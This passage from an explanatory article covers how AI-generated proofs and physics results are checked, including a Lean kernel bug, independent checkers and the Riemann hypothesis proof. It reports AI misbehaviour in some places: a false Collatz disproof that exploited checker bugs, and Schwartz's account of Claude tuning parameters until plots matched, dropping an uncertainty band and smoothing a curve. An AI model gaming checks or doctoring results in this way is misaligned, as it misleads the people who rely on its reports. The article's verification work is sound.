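To process a nested definition, the kernel generates a simpler helper type. If the original had a parameter that wasn't used to build its members, the helper type omitted it, so the kernel never checked the expression the author had supplied for it. The kernel could therefore accept an invalid expression.

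This couldn't happen in ordinary use, because the elaborator checks the same expression before the kernel receives the definition. The fault mattered only if a metaprogram sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls it an implementation bug, meaning that Lean's logical rules were fine but the code implemented them incorrectly. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Breitner reviewed it, and they released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

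Comparator would not have caught the false proof by itself, because it used the same Lean kernel. An independent checker should have caught it, and the obvious one to try was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped. But a version from a week earlier had an unrelated bug and wrongly accepted an expression used in the false proof, so the proof passed both programs.

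Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggests instead that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had recently become strong enough to find them.

De Moura concludes that using an independent checker still works, since the false proof depended on two different bugs in two programs. That seems fair, as an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. But an attacker, or an AI model, can use public bug reports to find out exactly what is wrong with older versions. A reviewer who checks a new AI-generated proof with a checker even a month out of date is taking an unnecessary risk, which is why the Lean (2026) release notes of 28 July told people to update nanoda too.

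The Collatz case shows only that a proof can exploit a bug in Lean, but that is a good enough reason to use a second checker. Some people worried that AI models would secretly look for such bugs when they couldn't find a real proof. In December, Breitner wrote that he had yet to see a model try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to, although some people had staged publicity stunts that made it look that way. He works on Lean, so he may be inclined to play down the danger.

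### More checkers

The developers' first response was to make it easier to use several checkers. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a website where anyone can submit one and compare it with the others. If two checkers give different results for the same proof, at least one of them has a bug, and people can look for it before it causes trouble.

The number of checkers matters less than how different they are. Kernels exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times points out. But lean4lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, had the same bug as the official kernel despite being written in a different language, because Carneiro had based his treatment of these type definitions on the official one. In July, checking a proof with both would have given no extra protection against this bug.

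By mid-October a single command, `lake check`, could export a proof and recheck it in a sandbox. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a stricter setting, `lake check --paranoid`, which runs four additional checkers. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, which could otherwise cause a wrong answer without warning.

Breitner describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026 that affected Lean's kernel, Lean's other checkers and other proof assistants.

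### Checkers with their own proof

Adding checkers makes an undetected bug less likely. It would be better to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem, much as Gonthier proved in Coq that his reducibility test was correct.

Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean, but in July his proof didn't yet cover the type definitions where the Collatz bug occurred. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when trying to finish that part. This is a point in favour of the method, since people who had read and tested the official kernel for years had missed the bug.

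Breitner didn't want to wait, so on 30 July, two days after the repair, he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If it simplified an expression, for example, it would also prove that the old and new versions meant the same thing. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow, and he gave it up.

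He then tried to prove the whole checker correct once, in advance, so that each run wouldn't need its own justification. The result was con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and needs 31 per cent fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

The proof gives everything that con-leche accepts a meaning in set theory. Each type stands for a set, and anything of that type stands for a member of the set. A theorem is a type and its proof is something of that type, so a proved theorem stands for a set with at least one member. `False` stands for the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`.

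Breitner's proof still assumes that the set theory it uses is free of contradictions. It has to assume something of the sort, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians are likely to worry about this, since a contradiction in set theory would undermine far more than Lean.

A more practical concern is that the official kernel, the program people were worried about, checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof, but only if this particular proof triggered it, and people can run other checkers on the same proof. Claude wrote the proof, so Buzzard's four questions apply to it too, starting with whether the consistency theorem says what people want it to say.

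Breitner's proof is about Con-leche as written in Lean, but running it also depends on the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions and on other software, such as a library for calculating with very large numbers. A bug in any of these could make a correct program give a wrong answer.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a checker written in Rust, which has a different compiler. To show that con-ron follows the same method, he used Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean so that people can prove things about them. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers would have the same bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against compiler errors. The two checkers would be a poor pair without the consistency proof, because they use the same method.

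### What people still have to trust

Adding checkers doesn't remove the risk of an error in the exported file, because they all read the same file. If lean4export wrote out a definition incorrectly, every checker could correctly accept a proof of a different statement from the one intended. A reviewer who uses comparator also relies on the sandbox and on the code that connects its parts. These programs are much smaller than Lean as a whole, but Breitner's proof doesn't cover them.

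Hardware faults are probably the smallest problem, because people can repeat the check on another machine, as they could with the 1976 calculations. Repeating it is quick for a proof of ordinary size, but for the largest AI-generated proofs it may require a machine like the one Anthropic lent Buzzard, so most mathematicians will have to rely on somebody else's report.

That report should identify the exact files, the formal statement and the version of every program used. In late July, someone could have truthfully said that the disproof of the Collatz conjecture had passed both Lean and nanoda.

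## How the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 was checked

Buzzard published his four questions on 12 November 2026. Eight days later, reviewers had to answer them for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person had read in full, and they did so in about a day.

### What Alpöge claimed and released

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. These are the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

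The zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a standard formula's prediction. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, where the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error for the numbers up to x is less than √x · ln x / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. For a trillion, this bound is about 1.1 million. Computers have counted the primes up to a trillion, but the bound also applies to numbers too large for any count to reach.

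On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note on his website, along with Lean code in 14 archive files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archives found 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments.

Alpöge published no paper. He wrote that it would be inappropriate to post "some massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'", and added in a footnote that his attempt at a prose version had passed 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated this figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said the figure had been a joke and apologised for the reactions. The joke concerned only the prose version, so it did not affect the Lean code.

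### Reading the statement

The main theorem in Alpöge's code is `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. The name after the colon is Mathlib's own definition, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. It says that a complex number s has real part 1/2 whenever it meets three conditions:

1. The zeta function, which Mathlib calls `riemannZeta`, is zero at s.
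2. No natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1).
3. s is not 1.

The second condition excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are the values of −2(n + 1) for n starting at 0. The definition also excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean requires one. The conditions therefore leave out nothing that a mathematician would want the theorem to cover.

A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`, which is harder to read. In 2025, Loeffler and Stoll's project used the theory built around that definition to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have made that proof fail.

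Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, provides another test. The inequality is that for every n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · ln ln n, where γ is about 0.577. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, below the bound of about 39,878. Maier reports that someone combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to get a formal proof of Robin's inequality, which passed a full Comparator run. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, so a reader can check its formal statement with school mathematics and a table of logarithms. If `riemannZeta` had meant something other than the zeta function, the inequality would have been very unlikely to follow from Alpöge's proof.

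### The checks of 20 and 21 November

The code's main theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four generalisations. Andrew Sutherland of MIT started checking the code on the day of the announcement. He gives the result of each check, with logs and finishing times. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran similar checks on his university's servers, starting from Alpöge's archive. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his checks finished on 21 November with no errors.

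| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | Broken or incomplete code | No errors in either run |
| Listing the axioms | Hidden assumptions, including a leftover `sorry` | Only the three standard axioms |
| Comparing library files with the official ones | An altered Mathlib | 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 others identical, byte for byte (Sutherland) |
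| Replaying every module through Lean's kernel | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | All accepted in both runs |
| nanoda on the exported proof | A bug in Lean's kernel | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads (Sutherland); 1,484,729 declarations, no errors (Rubinstein) |
| con-leche on the exported proof | A bug in Lean's kernel | 1,468,418 declarations accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads (Sutherland) |
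| con-leche's comparison of statements | A theorem with the right name and the wrong content | All five match the challenge file (Sutherland) |
| lean4lean on the compiled modules | A bug in Lean's kernel | All accepted, five of them on a second attempt (Sutherland) |

A declaration is a single item, such as a definition or theorem. The two totals differ, probably because nanoda and con-leche count declarations differently.

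Comparing the library files rules out a doctored Mathlib that defined `riemannZeta` as something simpler. Sutherland also confirmed that his exported challenge file was identical to one that a separate community project had published.

Nanoda and con-leche read the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof, while Lean's kernel and lean4lean worked from the compiled modules. Using both routes protects against faults in the export program and tampering with the compiled files.

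Most of the problems came from the tools. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules with long calculations, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one of its type definitions, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. The bundled lean4lean couldn't read the core library of Lean 4.33, the older version that the proof used. Sutherland recorded these outcomes as "declined" and "not applicable". Reports of checks should distinguish such outcomes from rejections, because a program that can't read a proof hasn't found an error in it.

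A more serious gap was that the first build had apparently run outside a sandbox. Maier reports that a second build, isolated from the network and the rest of the machine, produced an identical export. He also notes that parts of the code, like the false Collatz disproof, skip Lean's usual front-end checks and leave the kernel as the only safeguard, which made the independent kernels especially useful.

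Claude wrote the proof and also helped check it. It wrote the checker con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Readers do not have to rely on Claude alone, because other people wrote the checkers nanoda and lean4lean, and Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for repeating the checks. Running con-leche on it takes about 50 gigabytes of memory. IT Home's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* ("AI proof code for the Riemann hypothesis slashed by 99.5%") reports that independent checkers written in C# and Java also accepted the proof.

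### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

On the afternoon of 21 November, the people who develop and use Lean and its library published a joint statement, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and certifies that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". It answers Buzzard's questions in turn:

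1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export.
3. Comparator and con-leche had both confirmed that the theorem proved was Mathlib's.
4. Several checkers had accepted the exported proof.

The communities were therefore vouching for the formal statement of the hypothesis and the checking of its proof. They didn't claim that anybody had followed the mathematics, and their own statement has no individual signatures. They certified only the Riemann hypothesis, although the code has four other main theorems.

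The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that this check was still running on the morning of 22 November. The kernel stages of the main Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, were also unfinished. The communities may have been counting the official kernel's replay of the compiled modules, which had certainly passed, or a run by somebody else. Since nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean agreed, the discrepancy gives little reason to doubt the proof.

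### Which generalised statements the proof covers

The four other theorems are about Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function but with different weights on the terms. A simple one is

> 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

Its zeros help show how evenly the primes split between those that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and those that leave remainder 3.

Alpöge calls this result the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, or GRH. Sutherland specifies that the name here covers only Dirichlet L-functions, though mathematicians often use it for much broader families. Alpöge also expects the Extended Riemann Hypothesis to follow "with more time". That name usually refers to the zeta functions of number fields, which none of the five theorems covers.

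Writing a formal statement of GRH takes more care, because the trivial zeros vary from one L-function to another. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, a separate set of formal statements, puts them at the negative odd integers for L-functions like the one above. For others, the trivial zeros are 0, −2, −4, −6 and so on. Applying the exclusions from `RiemannHypothesis` to every Dirichlet L-function would therefore give a false statement. Rubinstein's verification page shows the five theorems in Lean and explains why they have the intended meaning. That page is the place to start for a reader who wants to rely on the generalised theorems, since the joint statement doesn't confirm them.

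### The shortened proof

Volunteers soon tried to shrink the code. According to IT Home, a project called rh-trim found that the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the proof, while the rest builds the mathematics it needs, much of it missing from Mathlib. But deleting everything that the main theorems didn't use saved only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and a reading edition has about 300,000. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications throughout, and compressed the result. Some parts needed completely different arguments, including one that removed the material on Vandiver's conjecture. The new version is therefore partly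 a new proof, and the original checks don't apply to it.

Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day. All 794 modules compiled using only the standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. He then ran Comparator in its strictest mode, which took five hours. It confirmed that the five theorems match the challenge file, and all six of its kernels accepted the proof. Rubinstein's computers don't allow the sandbox that Comparator normally uses, but Sutherland ran the same test in a sandbox on two machines, and it passed on both.

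This made the unfinished runs on the original code much less important, because anyone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can now rely on a complete Comparator run for a proof of the same statement. The check is also much easier to repeat. IT Home reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, while an ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the new version in an hour or two if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

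At 76,000 lines, the compact edition is not much longer than Gonthier's 60,000-line proof of the four-colour theorem. Reading it at ten lines a minute would take a little over three 40-hour weeks, compared with about 14 years for the original. Understanding it would take far longer, because the authors wrote it to be short. IT Home's estimate that a prose version would run to fewer than 1,300 pages is worthless, because it is scaled down from a figure of 250,000 pages that Alpöge had made up as a joke.

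### How far anyone understands the argument

Alpöge's note describes the method only in outline. He started from a technique that Sergei Stepanov used for a version of the Riemann hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. It relies on the fact that if a nonzero polynomial of degree D vanishes m times over at each of N points, then N × m is at most D. One can therefore show that there are few points by finding a polynomial of low degree that vanishes many times at each one.

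Vanishing many times has no obvious counterpart over the ordinary whole numbers. According to the note, Claude's decisive idea was to imitate this vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions belonging to one group of symmetries into functions belonging to another. The proof has to bound a sum over primes, and the number of lifts grows like the square root of that sum's length.

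Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major part in his repeated attempts with Claude, whereas most results in OpenAI's October release came from a simple prompt. But he wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis who had seen only the note at the time, said in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that he didn't think any human had been about to find the proof, and that he believed simpler ways to prove the hypothesis would be found.

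The most detailed attempt at an explanation is a draft that Rubinstein is writing with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the original zeta function. Version 1 had 164 pages and version 2, dated a day later on 22 November, has 265, so people can't have studied the added pages very closely.

Rubinstein's draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound, which he calls (M), for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates for Dirichlet characters, the weights that define Dirichlet L-functions. He proves the two estimates from published theorems. He reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright, so the draft doesn't prove (M). Version 2 works through the simplest case of the construction in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

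Because of the thirteen hypotheses, the draft isn't yet a proof that a person can read and judge. The hypotheses don't cast doubt on the theorem, because the checks of the Lean code don't depend on the draft. But a reader can't assume that the Lean code fills each gap, so someone has to compare each hypothesis with what the code proves, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Sernau's version has also replaced some of the original arguments since Rubinstein wrote version 2, so an explanation of the shorter proof may have to differ from version 2 in places.

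A proof written for people may come from Alessandro Maria Masullo. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he has a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI, which he had shared with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil of Stanford made the draft public hours after Alpöge's note appeared. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November, and until they finish, the case for believing the theorem rests on the Lean proofs.

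## Checking AI results in theoretical physics

Lean could settle the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had long agreed on its exact statement. Theoretical physicists often have no such statement to give a proof assistant, so people have to judge the derivation themselves. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is an exception, but even there the hardest question was whether the theorem described the right theory.

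### Why a formal check is seldom available

A proof assistant such as Lean needs exact premises, but physicists often start from rules that work without anyone knowing exactly why. In quantum field theory, for example, physicists add up contributions from every possible history of a field, though nobody has rigorously defined that sum for most realistic theories.

Approximations are also hard to check. A physicist who drops a term because it looks small is usually relying on experience. Lean could check a proof that the term never exceeds 1 per cent of the answer, but someone would have to find that proof first, which may be harder than doing the original calculation.

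A derivation with exact premises and no approximations can still fail to describe nature, and checking its algebra won't reveal the failure. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that unites three of the four fundamental forces using a symmetry called SU(5). Its simplest version predicts that protons decay often enough for experiments to have detected it by now, but they haven't.

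In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, Vishnu Jejjala of the University of the Witwatersrand similarly argues that the Yang–Mills result shows language models can carry out long technical arguments when someone has set the goal and written down the criteria. In quantum gravity, physicists still have to choose the right principles. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town adds that they haven't even agreed on what there is to prove.

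This affects how much effort a long AI-written manuscript deserves. Peter Woit argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that when Lean has verified something new and important, mathematicians know the paper may be worth studying closely. He sees no comparable reason to read an unverified physics paper. When a reader asked why he had dismissed a machine-written paper on quantum gravity that seemed clearly explained, Woit replied that he had seen thousands of similar claims come to nothing, and that OpenAI had a record of making misleading ones. These are sensible reasons for not reading the paper, but they don't identify a mistake in it.

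### The usual tests

Physicists do have tests for a new formula, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest:

1. **Units.** Both sides must measure the same kind of thing. A formula for a speed can't give an answer in kilograms.
2. **Known limits.** The formula must give the known answer in special cases, like the pendulum's small swings.
3. **Symmetries.** The result must respect the symmetries of the problem and the conservation laws that follow from them. Energy is conserved, for example, because the laws involved don't change with time.
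4. **Numerical evaluation.** A computer works out the quantity directly for some particular values, without using the formula, and the two answers should agree.
5. **Independent derivation.** Someone gets the result again by a different method, preferably without having seen the first one.

A collision between two balls shows why one test isn't enough. A ball of mass m₁ moving at speed v hits a stationary ball of mass m₂ head-on, and no energy is lost. How fast does the second ball move afterwards? Suppose an AI model proposes

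> 2m₁²v / (m₁² + m₂²).

The units are right, because the masses cancel and leave a speed. If the masses are equal, the formula gives v, which is what happens in billiards when the first ball stops and the second moves off at the first ball's original speed. The formula also correctly gives a speed near zero for a very heavy second ball and 2v for a very light one.

Now suppose a 2 kg ball hits a 1 kg ball at 3 metres per second. The formula gives the second ball a speed of 4.8 metres per second, and conservation of momentum leaves the first ball with 0.6. The collision would raise the total kinetic energy from 9 joules to 11.88 joules, so the formula is wrong.

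Checking conservation laws isn't enough either. Suppose another model's answer is that the second ball stays at rest and the first continues at speed v. This conserves energy and momentum, but the first ball would have to pass through the second.

| Test | 2m₁²v / (m₁² + m₂²) | 0 | 2m₁v / (m₁ + m₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Equal masses: speed v | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Very heavy second ball: speed near 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
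| Very light second ball: speed near 2v | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Energy conserved, given momentum | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last formula is correct, and its result is easy to derive independently. The centre of mass of the two balls moves at 2 metres per second. To someone moving with it, the balls approach at 1 and 2 metres per second, and each reverses direction without changing speed. Adding the 2 metres per second back gives 1 for the first ball and 4 for the second, which matches the formula.

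But if the balls are made of wet clay, they stick together and both move at 2 metres per second. The correct formula passes every test in the table but is wrong for clay, because it is based on the premise that no energy is lost. Someone who knows how clay behaves has to notice that this premise is false.

### The gluon amplitude

The best-known AI result in theoretical physics from early 2026 was unusually easy to test. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate how likely gluons are to scatter in a particular way. At "tree level", which includes only the simplest diagrams, many of these amplitudes are surprisingly simple.

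Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, or helicities, labelled plus and minus. According to OpenAI, standard textbook arguments suggest that the tree-level amplitude is zero if one gluon is minus and all the others are plus. Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, with Kevin Weil of OpenAI, showed in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that there are exceptions.

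In the textbook argument, a convenient choice of how to describe the gluons makes every term vanish. This choice involves dividing by quantities that depend on the gluons' directions. For certain arrangements, which the paper calls half-collinear, these quantities are zero and the argument fails. The exception had been easy to overlook because, apart from trivial cases, these arrangements can't occur with real momenta in ordinary spacetime. They need complex momenta or two time dimensions.

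The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the expressions quickly grew longer. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Derives New Theoretical Physics Result in Landmark AI Discovery*, GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons n. The formula describes one minus gluon decaying into n − 1 plus gluons. It is a product of simple factors that depend only on the signs of certain combinations of momenta, so the amplitude is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries.

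A pattern in the first few cases does not prove that the pattern holds in general. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but at most 31 for six points, rather than 32.

The group therefore needed a proof. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model, which Strominger called "Super Chat", proved the formula after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking the proof down, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. This suggests that the proof was an ordinary written argument, although some reports call it a formal proof.

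They also ran two standard checks. The first was the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds each amplitude from those with fewer gluons. This is a very strong test, because the recursion and its starting values determine the answer for every n, so a formula that satisfies both must be right. The second was Weinberg's soft theorem, which gives the known behaviour of an amplitude as the energy of one gluon shrinks to zero. A wrong formula could pass this check, because it tests only that limit.

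So there is little reason to doubt the formula, but its significance is more debatable. Lupsasca called it "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI", but he works for OpenAI, and people had chosen the problem and calculated the cases in which the model found the pattern. Strominger was more cautious about what the model had added. He said the physicists might have found a clever trick the next day, or never.

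The result also predicts nothing new at particle colliders, because the special arrangements don't occur there. Physicists often study such unphysical cases to learn about a theory's structure, so this isn't a flaw, but the title alone could easily mislead a reader. The group later used the same approach for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

### Schwartz's calculation with Claude

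Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, tried something closer to everyday research. In *Vibe physics*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, he describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a whole calculation with written instructions, much as he would supervise a graduate student. He never edited the files himself.

The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. It is 0 when the particles fly off in two opposite directions and 1 when they spread evenly in all directions. With three particles it can't exceed 3/4, so the simplest prediction drops abruptly to zero there. Corrections near the drop are large, and physicists have to add up infinitely many of them, a procedure called resummation.

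Schwartz got a paper in about two weeks and estimated that the work would normally have taken a year. The paper went through more than a hundred drafts, and the mistakes he describes would have been hard to see in the finished text:

- When a plot disagreed with what it should have shown, Claude adjusted parameters until the curves matched instead of looking for the error.
- It left out one source of uncertainty because the resulting band looked too wide, and smoothed a curve to make it look better.
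- The central formula, on which everything else depended, was wrong. Claude had taken it from a similar problem without making the necessary changes.

Schwartz found such problems by questioning Claude about particular steps and plots. Catching the wrong formula took more knowledge of the subject, because he had to recognise that part of the formula belonged to a different problem.

The adjusted plots are the most worrying of these for anyone who uses the tests above. Numerical agreement is good evidence when the calculation and the formula are independent. If whoever wrote the formula can also change the numbers until they match it, their agreement is not evidence. A reviewer should therefore ask for the code and rerun the comparison with the parameters fixed in advance or, better, write a separate program, as Allaire did for the four-colour theorem.

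Schwartz's account describes a single calculation, so it doesn't give an error rate for AI physics. He chose the problem because he could judge the answer, and newer models have since overtaken the one he used. He also read the work far more attentively than most papers are read.

### Hsu's paper and its referees

Journal referees can't be expected to provide that kind of supervision. In 2025 Steve Hsu of Michigan State University published a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea, he said, came from GPT-5. It examines whether proposals to make the equations of quantum mechanics nonlinear are compatible with relativity.

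In relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so there are many ways to divide spacetime into successive moments. A theory has to give the same final answer whichever way is used. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation describes how a quantum system changes from one such moment to another. GPT-5 suggested using it to derive a condition that a nonlinear theory would have to satisfy. Hsu had AI models check one another's work during the project.

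Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London, who works on related questions, argued that the paper was flawed and that peer review had missed the flaw. In his view, the calculation didn't test what the paper said it tested. Hsu defended the paper.

If Oppenheim is right, more checks of the algebra wouldn't have helped much, because every step can be valid while the final condition is the wrong one for the question. Several AI models checking one another could easily miss this error if they all use the first model's description of what the condition means. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by agreeing on a formal statement beforehand, but Hsu's referees had to judge from the prose whether the condition was the right one.

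### OpenAI's Yang–Mills claim

The Yang–Mills problem did have a written statement, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. OpenAI claims to have solved only the first half, the existence of the theory, and not the mass gap.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | OpenAI's models produce a prose proof that Yang–Mills theory exists |
| 18 September | They produce one for quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons |
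| 16 October | They finish the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the results |
| 10 November | Five outside physicists say they are satisfied with the Yang–Mills proof and release about a million lines of Lean |
| 25 November | They release everything else, including the 1,147-page text |

The September and October dates come from OpenAI's announcement, which *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes. The announcement also claimed "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". The Standard Model is the accepted theory of all known particles and forces except gravity.

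OpenAI published the mathematics results it announced that day, but Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company left the release of the physics material to a group of outside experts. OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit and asked the group to make sure earlier researchers were credited.

According to *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) ("AI storms Yang–Mills theory"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form and lead the committee. He recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook.

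Jaffe had helped write the problem, so he was well placed to judge whether the theorem matched it. Woit complained that Jaffe was the only one of the five who specialised in rigorous constructions of quantum field theories. The lack of other specialists matters more for following the proof than for comparing the theorem with ordinary physics, which all five know well.

### What the committee checked

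The committee's second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), dates from 3 November. The members wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones, and whether the code agreed with the prose version.

A week later they declared themselves satisfied. They vouched for the formal statement but not for the 1,147 pages of prose, which they didn't claim to understand fully. Woit says the committee's written assessments mainly check that the Lean theorem matches the result claimed in the prose. This check is important, but it doesn't show that the prose and the code contain the same proof, and for Navier–Stokes they turned out not to.

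In a fourth statement, on 25 November, the committee also reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). A routine Lean check would have missed this. The committee formulated stronger tests of its own, and the proof passed them.

The way people construct a quantum field theory shows how such a theorem can be too weak. They usually replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points inside a finite box. Everything is well defined on the grid, and a computer can simulate the theory there. They then have to show that the theory approaches a definite limit as the grid spacing shrinks to zero and the box grows to fill all of space.

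Mint reports that OpenAI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers, developed in the 1980s. Witten said Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated. He thought mathematicians would have finished it by the 1990s if there had been ten Balabans. Jaffe and Witten had been less hopeful about extending the result to infinite volume. They wrote that known methods would probably work for a finite box, which would itself be a major breakthrough, but they didn't suggest how to take this further step.

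The limit may also be a different theory from the one on the grid. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that this happens to φ⁴, a simpler four-dimensional theory whose particles interact on the grid but not in the limit. A theorem that established only the existence of some limit would also hold for φ⁴, even though that limit is not the theory people wanted.

A commenter on Woit's blog raised the same worry about Yang–Mills, asking what would happen if OpenAI had "accidentally created a free quantum field theory in a complicated way". He hadn't seen a standard list of checks that would settle the question. Jaffe and Witten mention one property that a genuine Yang–Mills theory should have, asymptotic freedom, which roughly means that the quantum field behaves much like the classical one at short distances. This is in effect a known limit, like the ones for the colliding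 balls.

### Does it solve half of the prize problem?

Woit objects to counting the result as half of a solution. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he bases this objection on a quote from Jaffe and Witten, who exclude "weak-existence (compactness)" unless other techniques also establish properties of the limit.

A sequence of numbers shows what compactness does and doesn't give. The sequence

> −2, 3/2, −4/3, 5/4, −6/5, 7/6, …

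never leaves the range from −2 to 2. A theorem about compactness guarantees that one can pick out infinitely many of its terms that approach a single number. But the positive terms approach 1 and the negative terms approach −1, so the theorem doesn't say which limit one gets. A weak existence proof for Yang–Mills theory does something similar with a sequence of grids and boxes. It shows that some choice of them leads to a limit, while another choice might lead to a different one.

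According to Head Topics, the paper accompanying OpenAI's proof states that the proof doesn't show that the infinite-volume limit is unique or that there is a mass gap. This supports Woit's description of the result. The disagreement is therefore about whether the proof establishes enough other properties of the limit to qualify for the exception in Jaffe and Witten's rule.

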